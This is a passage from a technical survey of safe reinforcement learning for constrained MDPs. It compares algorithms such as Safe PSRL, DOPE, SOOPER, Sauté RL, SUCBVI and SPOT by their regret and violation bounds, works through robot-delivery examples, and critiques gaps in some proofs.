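*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) introduces Safe PSRL, which keeps the shrinking margin of OptPess-PrimalDual but drops its bonuses. Safe PSRL starts with a prior distribution over transition models and updates it with each observed transition. At the start of each episode, it samples one model from the updated distribution and plans as if that model were true, with the budget lowered by $\varepsilon_k$. It then adjusts the multiplier as OptPess-PrimalDual does.

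The robot explores because the models are drawn at random. If it knows little about a corridor, some of the models will make the corridor look attractive, and the robot will try it. As data accumulate, the draws become more alike. This method is a purer form of uniform pessimism than OptPess-PrimalDual because it makes no state-dependent adjustment to the reward or the cost.

The algorithm assumes that every model in the prior has some policy with a cost of at most $d-\xi$, though the agent need not know that policy. Its bounds hold on average over real environments drawn from the prior, so unused budget in one environment can offset a violation in another. The table gives the leading regret terms in a common notation.

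| Algorithm | Pessimism | Known in advance | Violation | Leading term of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | state-dependent | baseline policy and its cost | no hard violation | $\frac{H^3}{\xi}\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^3\lvert\mathcal A\rvert K}$ |
| DOPE | state-dependent | baseline policy and its cost | no hard violation | $\frac{H^3}{\xi}\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert K}$ |
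| DOPE+ | mostly state-dependent | baseline policy and its cost | no hard violation | $\frac{H^{2.5}}{\xi}\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert K}$ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | shrinking margin | achievable cost only | bounded signed violation | $\frac{H^3}{\xi}\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^3\lvert\mathcal A\rvert K}$ |
| Safe PSRL | shrinking margin | achievable cost and prior | bounded signed violation, on average | $\frac{H^{2.5}}{\xi}\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert K}$, on average |

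No algorithm can guarantee regret below order $H^{1.5}\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|K}$, even without a constraint. When the gap $\xi$ is a fixed fraction of $H$, DOPE+'s guarantee is within a factor of about $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$ of this limit. Safe PSRL's guarantee in the table matches the limit, but for an easier problem, because it assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode. The other four algorithms allow these probabilities to change from step to step, so they have up to $H$ times as many to learn.

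Kalagarla and colleagues compared Safe PSRL with DOPE on the media task, with a buffer of 10 packets, a budget of 5 and a baseline cost of 1. Over 400,000 episodes, Safe PSRL had much lower regret. A few of its first policies broke the constraint because the multiplier starts at zero and takes time to rise. DOPE ran the baseline policy for so long that its regret grew almost linearly.

This comparison of Safe PSRL and DOPE comes closest here to testing a uniform margin against a state-dependent penalty, but the result depends on tuning. Kalagarla and colleagues multiplied their margin by 0.05 to avoid excessive caution. Even in the last episode, the formula gives a margin of about 17.5, more than three times the budget, which the scaling reduces to about 0.9. They do not mention reducing DOPE's penalty in a similar way, and their violation bound does not cover the scaled margin. Part of Safe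 PSRL's advantage may therefore come from weaker pessimism or posterior sampling rather than the uniform margin.

### Why a narrow gap is expensive

All five regret bounds grow as the gap $\xi$ narrows. In the mixing argument above, a policy with a penalty of 4 can run on two thirds of episodes if the gap is 8, but on only a fifth if the gap is 1. The state-dependent algorithms need larger bonuses to make up for this, which lead the planner to overestimate rewards by more. For a uniform margin, mixing with the baseline shows that the loss of reward is at most $\varepsilon_kH/\xi$ per episode. Both kinds of algorithm therefore have a factor of $H/\xi$ in their regret.

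The baseline phase grows even faster as the gap $\xi$ shrinks. DOPE cannot leave the baseline until the baseline's penalties fall to about $\xi$. Since they shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, this takes on the order of $1/\xi^2$ episodes, so halving the gap makes the phase about four times as long. SOOPER, from Wendl and colleagues, switches to the baseline during an episode when necessary, so it does not need a separate baseline phase.

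These are worst-case results, and a narrower gap can help in practice. Bura and colleagues tried baselines that used more of the budget and found that regret fell slightly. A less cautious baseline has a smaller gap but may also earn more reward, so each episode that uses it loses less reward. The bounds do not reflect this because they allow for a loss of up to $H$ in every baseline episode.

### The extra data for strict safety

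Online learning combines the data needed for exploration with the data needed to meet the limit exactly. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, remove the exploration problem by letting the agent request a sample of the next state for any state and action. They use discounted costs and study how many samples the agent needs to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best reward. Let $\zeta$ be the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest policy.

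| Requirement | Samples needed, up to logarithms |
|---|---|
| Violation of at most $\epsilon$ | $\dfrac{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$ |
| No violation | $\dfrac{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |

The first number is the same as for an unconstrained problem. Strict safety multiplies it by $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, where the largest possible cost is 100, this factor rises from 4 at $\zeta=50$ to 100 at $\zeta=10$ and 10,000 at $\zeta=1$.

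The factor comes from the reward lost by tightening the budget. To rule out violations, the planner must lower the budget by a margin $m$ that covers the error in its cost estimate. It can meet the lower budget by mixing in the safest policy, which loses at most a fraction $m/\zeta$ of a reward that can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Keeping this loss below $\epsilon$ requires $m\le\epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, so the cost estimate must be at least that precise. Because errors shrink as one over the square root of the number of samples, the data needed grow as $1/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so on the hardest problems no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors, whatever form its pessimism takes.

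Their algorithm reaches this limit with a uniform margin. It samples every state-action pair the same number of times, so there are no differences in visit counts, which state-dependent penalties mostly rely on. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also tightens the constraint uniformly, for problems that limit the long-run average cost, and again finds that the number of samples needed grows as $1/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

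Liu, Li and Yang obtain similar results for an agent that has to explore. They subtract an uncertainty term from the cost of each state and action and lower the budget by a fixed margin, much as OptPess-PrimalDual does. If the final policy may exceed the budget by $\epsilon$, on the order of $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough. If it may not exceed the budget at all, the number rises to $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H^5/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$. In the three-state task, always moving has zero cost, so $\zeta$ is 3 and strict safety multiplies this bound by $H^2/\zeta^2=4$.

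This guarantee applies only to the final policy the algorithm returns. The policies it runs while learning may exceed the budget, because they treat uncertain costs optimistically. A uniform margin is therefore close to optimal, in the worst case, for an agent that learns in a simulator or a test area where violations do no harm. In an occupied building, the agent must be safe in every episode, and among these algorithms only those with a penalty on each state and action guarantee this.

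## Budgets tracked during an episode and limits at every step

Even the algorithms with no hard violation limit only the expected cost of each policy they run. With a budget of 10, the delivery robot may incur no cost on nine trips out of ten and a cost of 100 on the tenth, because the average is still 10. A running budget prevents this by subtracting each cost as it occurs and requiring that the remainder not fall below zero on any trip. With a limit on the cost of every step, a quiet corridor cannot make up for a collision in the lobby.

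### What the robot can offset

An expected budget often leaves room for the robot to briefly visit a place where the model is unreliable. If the model may underestimate the cost of a step on the wet tiles by up to 0.9, and crossing them takes one step, this error adds at most 0.9 to the cost of the trip. The robot can also cross on only some trips, which lowers the average added cost. A running budget still allows the crossing if enough of it remains.

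A limit at every step allows no such trade. Suppose the limit is 1. In the corridor, the model predicts a cost of 0.5 per step and may be too low by up to 0.1. On the tiles, it predicts 0.2 and may be too low by up to 0.9. Adding a separate margin for each place gives worst-case costs of 0.6 and 1.1, so the robot may use the corridor but not the tiles. A uniform margin must exceed 0.8 to rule out the tiles, which also rules out the corridor. Lowering the limit by the average error, 0.5, permits both.

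If the designer knows the costs and only the transitions are uncertain, a strict step limit depends on which next states are possible, however unlikely they are. A model that puts the probability of a collision at 1% when it is really 2% underestimates the collision's contribution to the expected cost by half. But under a step limit that forbids collisions, that model still rules out the same actions as the correct one.

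### SOOPER's switch to a safe policy

SOOPER, from Wendl and colleagues, tracks the cost during each episode to decide when to switch to a careful policy.

1. Start with a careful policy, called the prior, that meets the budget in every model the designer considers plausible. SPiDR can supply one, as can penalized training on recorded data.
2. Fit an ensemble of neural networks to all the data so far, and let $u(s,a)$ be their disagreement about the next state.
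3. Estimate $Q(s,a)$, the penalized cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the prior from then on. Each step along this path counts as $c+\lambda u$.
4. At each step of a real episode, draw an action from the learned policy and check whether

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{cost so far}}+\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

5. If so, take the action. Otherwise, follow the prior to the end of the episode.
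6. After the episode, refit the model and improve the learned policy in simulation.

The next table follows one trip with a budget of 10. The figures are invented and leave out discounting. The robot crosses the wet tiles on the way out and on the way back, and its delivery in the lobby incurs a cost of 5.

| Place | Cost so far | Predicted cost from here | Penalty | Total | Policy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
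| Wet tiles, outward | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | learned |
| Lobby | 0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 7 | learned |
| Corridor | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 | learned |
| Wet tiles, return | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 | prior |

The tiles, the action and the estimate are the same both times, but the robot crosses on the way out and switches to the prior on the way back. It would cross whenever its accumulated cost was below 4. After more data reduce the penalty on the tiles to 2, the total on the return is 9 and the robot can cross again.

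A uniform margin large enough for the tiles would be 4, leaving a budget of 6. Without the penalties, the total in the lobby is 6.5, so the robot would switch there before making its delivery, even though the model predicts the lobby well.

Discounting loosens the test over time, because later costs count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that has spent none of its budget of 10 can accept an estimate of up to 27 after 100 steps.

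Wendl and colleagues also use the switch to train the learned policy. Each simulated episode ends where the switch would occur, with a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. The policy therefore learns to avoid the switch when doing so earns more reward. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration. In tests on a cartpole and a simulated race car, costs fell during training with these early endings but stayed high without them.

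### What SOOPER guarantees

According to Wendl and colleagues' theorem, the expected cost stays within $d$ in every episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for the whole run. They assume Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics and costs with known bounds on how fast they change, a model whose error estimates cover the true dynamics everywhere, and a safe prior. For $n$ state variables and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the theorem needs a pessimism scale of

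$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt n)\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\beta$ sets the width of the error estimates and $\bar C$ is at least the largest cost of a step. With $\gamma=0.99$, six state variables, $\bar C=\beta=1$ and $\sigma=0.01$, $\lambda$ is about 34,000. A disagreement of 0.0001 would then add 3.4 to the cost of a step. The penalty grows as the noise shrinks, so the formula suits precise machines badly.

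The proof also has a gap, which matters even when the model is exact. Suppose the budget is 5 and the robot moves from the dock with equal probability to the lobby, where even the prior would incur a cost of 8, or to the corridor, where the prior would incur none. At the dock the estimate is 4, so the test passes. In the lobby the robot switches to the prior and incurs 8. In the corridor it has incurred no cost, so the test allows the learned policy to take an action that costs 4.9. The expected cost is $\frac12\times 8+\frac12\times 4.9=6.45$, which exceeds the budget.

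To stay within a budget of 5 on average, the robot could use only 2 in the corridor, because the rest has to cover the trips that end in the lobby. The proof treats episodes with and without a switch as separate cases, so it doesn't account for bad luck making the switch more likely.

Lowering the budget in the test by a uniform margin $m$ keeps the expected cost within $d$, provided that the noise in one step can raise the prior's expected total cost by at most $m$ and that the prior meets the budget from every starting state. For a nearly deterministic robot, $m$ would be small. Even with this margin, a single trip can exceed $d$, because the estimate of the prior's future cost is an average.

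In other cases the test is stricter than a limit on expected cost. Suppose the budget is 0.6 and the robot is equally likely to start on either of two streets. On the first, a delivery earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The second has no customers. Delivering whenever possible has an expected cost of 0.5, which is within the budget, but SOOPER never allows the delivery because its cost of 1 exceeds 0.6.

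This example conflicts with Wendl and colleagues' second theorem, which bounds the regret over $N$ episodes by a constant times $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much can be learned about the dynamics from data. If $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, the average regret per episode should shrink towards zero, but in the two-street example it stays at 0.5 if the prior never delivers. The proof requires the best policy to pass the test with a margin after every possible history, and an average cost below $d$ does not guarantee that.

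### SOOPER's tests

The simulated tests used a cartpole, a two-legged walker, a humanoid, a point robot among hazards and a race car. SPiDR trained the priors in simulators whose dynamics differed from those of the test environment. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with a primal-dual solver, CRPO and SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy. All the methods started from the same priors. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks, and it earned at least as much reward as every other method that did. The reported costs are averages over 128 episodes, so they do not show how often single episodes exceeded the budget.

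On a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward over five training runs and kept the measured cost within the budget. It also worked with a prior trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the car. In simulation, it stayed safe when random errors of up to 0.25 disturbed controls that range from −1 to 1, though the priors were trained without such errors.

Wendl and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ on the cartpole. Larger values kept the cost within the budget more consistently, while smaller values gave somewhat more reward. One could test whether the penalty should vary between states by removing it from $Q$ and lowering the budget in the switching rule instead.

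### Adding the remaining budget to the state

SOOPER's switch depends on how much of the budget is left, but its learned policy, as written, sees only the state of the robot. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the policy this information by adding the remaining budget $z$ to the state. It starts at $z_0=d$ and changes at each step by

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

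Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the remainder in terms of costs incurred now. SOOPER's rule is then to switch when $Q(s_t,a_t)\ge z_t$.

Once $z$ falls below zero, Sauté RL replaces the reward with a fixed penalty at every step. The problem no longer has a separate constraint, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite, an optimal policy with a finite expected loss stays within the budget with probability one. In practice, training needs a finite penalty. On a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but some episodes went over budget again at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because such large penalties made training unstable.

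On the same task, CPO and a Lagrangian solver met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely because the policies favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Sauté RL had the best overall results. Without $z$ in the state, its policy left much of the budget unused and performed the task much worse. A policy with no information about the remaining budget has to be cautious in every episode, much as it would be under a uniform margin.

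A policy trained with $z$ can also work with budgets it was not trained for. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and ran them with budgets of 40 and 80. Apart from a few unsafe episodes, they performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets. Policies trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 were safer. A designer could therefore tune a uniform margin $m$ on a real robot by starting $z$ at $d-m$. Changing $m$ would not require retraining, whereas changing SPiDR's $\lambda$ does.

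Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes reducing them by varying the starting budget as training proceeds. One of its two methods sets the budget with a proportional-integral controller, much as CAP adapts $\kappa$, and the other learns which budget to use.

### A running budget does not correct the model

A policy learns from simulated trips how much each action is likely to reduce $z$. If the simulator underestimates the cost, the policy will start manoeuvres that it can't complete within the real budget, and it may be too late to avoid the cost by the time the problem appears in $z$.

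Tracking the budget and allowing for model error are separate safeguards, as a test on the balancing cartpole shows. As and colleagues tested the penalty set by $\lambda$ on this task with two solvers, one of which was Sauté RL with PPO as the learning algorithm. Sauté RL aims to keep every episode within the budget, but without the penalty its policy broke the constraint. Raising $\lambda$ fixed this with only a small loss of reward.

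When the two are combined, each penalty $\lambda v$ reduces the counter $z$ during training, along with the ordinary cost. If the real robot subtracts only measured costs, its counter will show more budget left than it would have in training after the same trip, and the policy may become less cautious. To prevent this, the robot would have to run the simulators alongside the real system and subtract the penalty for their disagreement as well.

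### Learning under a limit at every step

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) studies an agent that has to learn which states are over the limit. Its algorithm, SUCBVI, does not assume that a safe action is always available. The measure of violation adds up the excess over the limit at every step, so steps below the limit cannot offset it. Over $T$ steps in total, in episodes of $H$ steps, the bounds are

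$$\text{violation: }\tilde O\big(\sqrt{|\mathcal S|\,T}\big),\qquad \text{regret: }\tilde O\big(\sqrt{H^3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,T}\big).$$

A violation bound of this size arises if the agent avoids a state only once it has enough data to tell that the state is over the limit. After $n$ visits, the estimated cost is off by about $1/\sqrt n$, so a state that still looks acceptable can exceed the limit by only about that much. Adding this up over all visits to all states gives roughly $2\sqrt{|\mathcal S|T}$. With 64 states and a million steps, $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|T}$ is 8,000, or 0.008 per step before constants and logarithms. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on how these bounds grow with $|\mathcal S|$ and $T$.

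Such an agent still breaks the limit, though less and less. A pessimistic agent would enter a state only if the estimated cost plus the possible error were below the limit. If it judged the possible error from visit counts alone, it would never enter a new state.

OptPess-LP escapes this deadlock by mixing in its baseline, but under a step limit one episode cannot offset another. The agent then needs another source of knowledge, such as a model that generalizes from one state to similar ones.

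### When the budget itself is unknown

All the methods so far assume that the designer knows the limit. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) consider an agent that has to estimate it, like a self-driving car on roads with unfamiliar rules. The limit again applies to the expected total over an episode. They require a safety score of at least $\alpha$, so a pessimistic agent raises $\alpha$, which is equivalent to lowering a cost budget.

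Whenever the agent takes an action, it observes a noisy value of the threshold for that state and action. Their algorithm, SPOT, averages the values from a fixed fraction of the most recent episodes and adds a margin of

$$\min\Big\{H,\;2H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|HT/\delta)}{N}}\Big\},$$

where $m$ is the number of constraints, $T$ the number of episodes and $N$ the number of visits in that window. The margin allows for uncertainty about the limit, not about the transitions, but like a cost penalty it is larger for rarely tried actions. For a task with three states, two actions, six steps, one constraint, 400,000 episodes and $\delta=0.05$, it stays at its maximum of 6 for the first 78 visits and falls to 0.6 after about 7,800.

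The theorem assumes that some policy scores above the pessimistic threshold. This cannot be true in the early episodes, because the threshold is $H$ before the agent has any data, and no policy can score more than $H$ in an episode.

SPOT's regret and violation both grow as $\sqrt T$ even with the pessimistic threshold, probably because it still uses optimistic estimates of everything else, including the safety scores and the transitions. It also uses a signed measure of violation.

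Zuo and He conclude that a pessimistic threshold reduces violations and increases regret, while an optimistic one, which subtracts the margin, does the opposite. They also suggest blending the two with a setting between 0 and 1, which would act as a pessimism scale. Their bounds only weakly support the conclusion about violations. With four constraints, $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|=100$, and a window covering all past episodes, the terms for uncertainty about the threshold are $40H^2\sqrt T$ in the pessimistic violation bound and $24H^2\sqrt T$ in the optimistic one, before constants and logarithms. These are upper limits, so they do not show which version would violate the constraints more often.

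SPOT's window is meant to track limits that change over time, but the convergence proof compares the estimate with a threshold whose average stays fixed. If the window covers the latest half of episodes and the real limit becomes stricter at episode 900, about 80% of the window still describes the old limit at episode 1,000. The margin does not grow in response, because it depends only on the number of visits.
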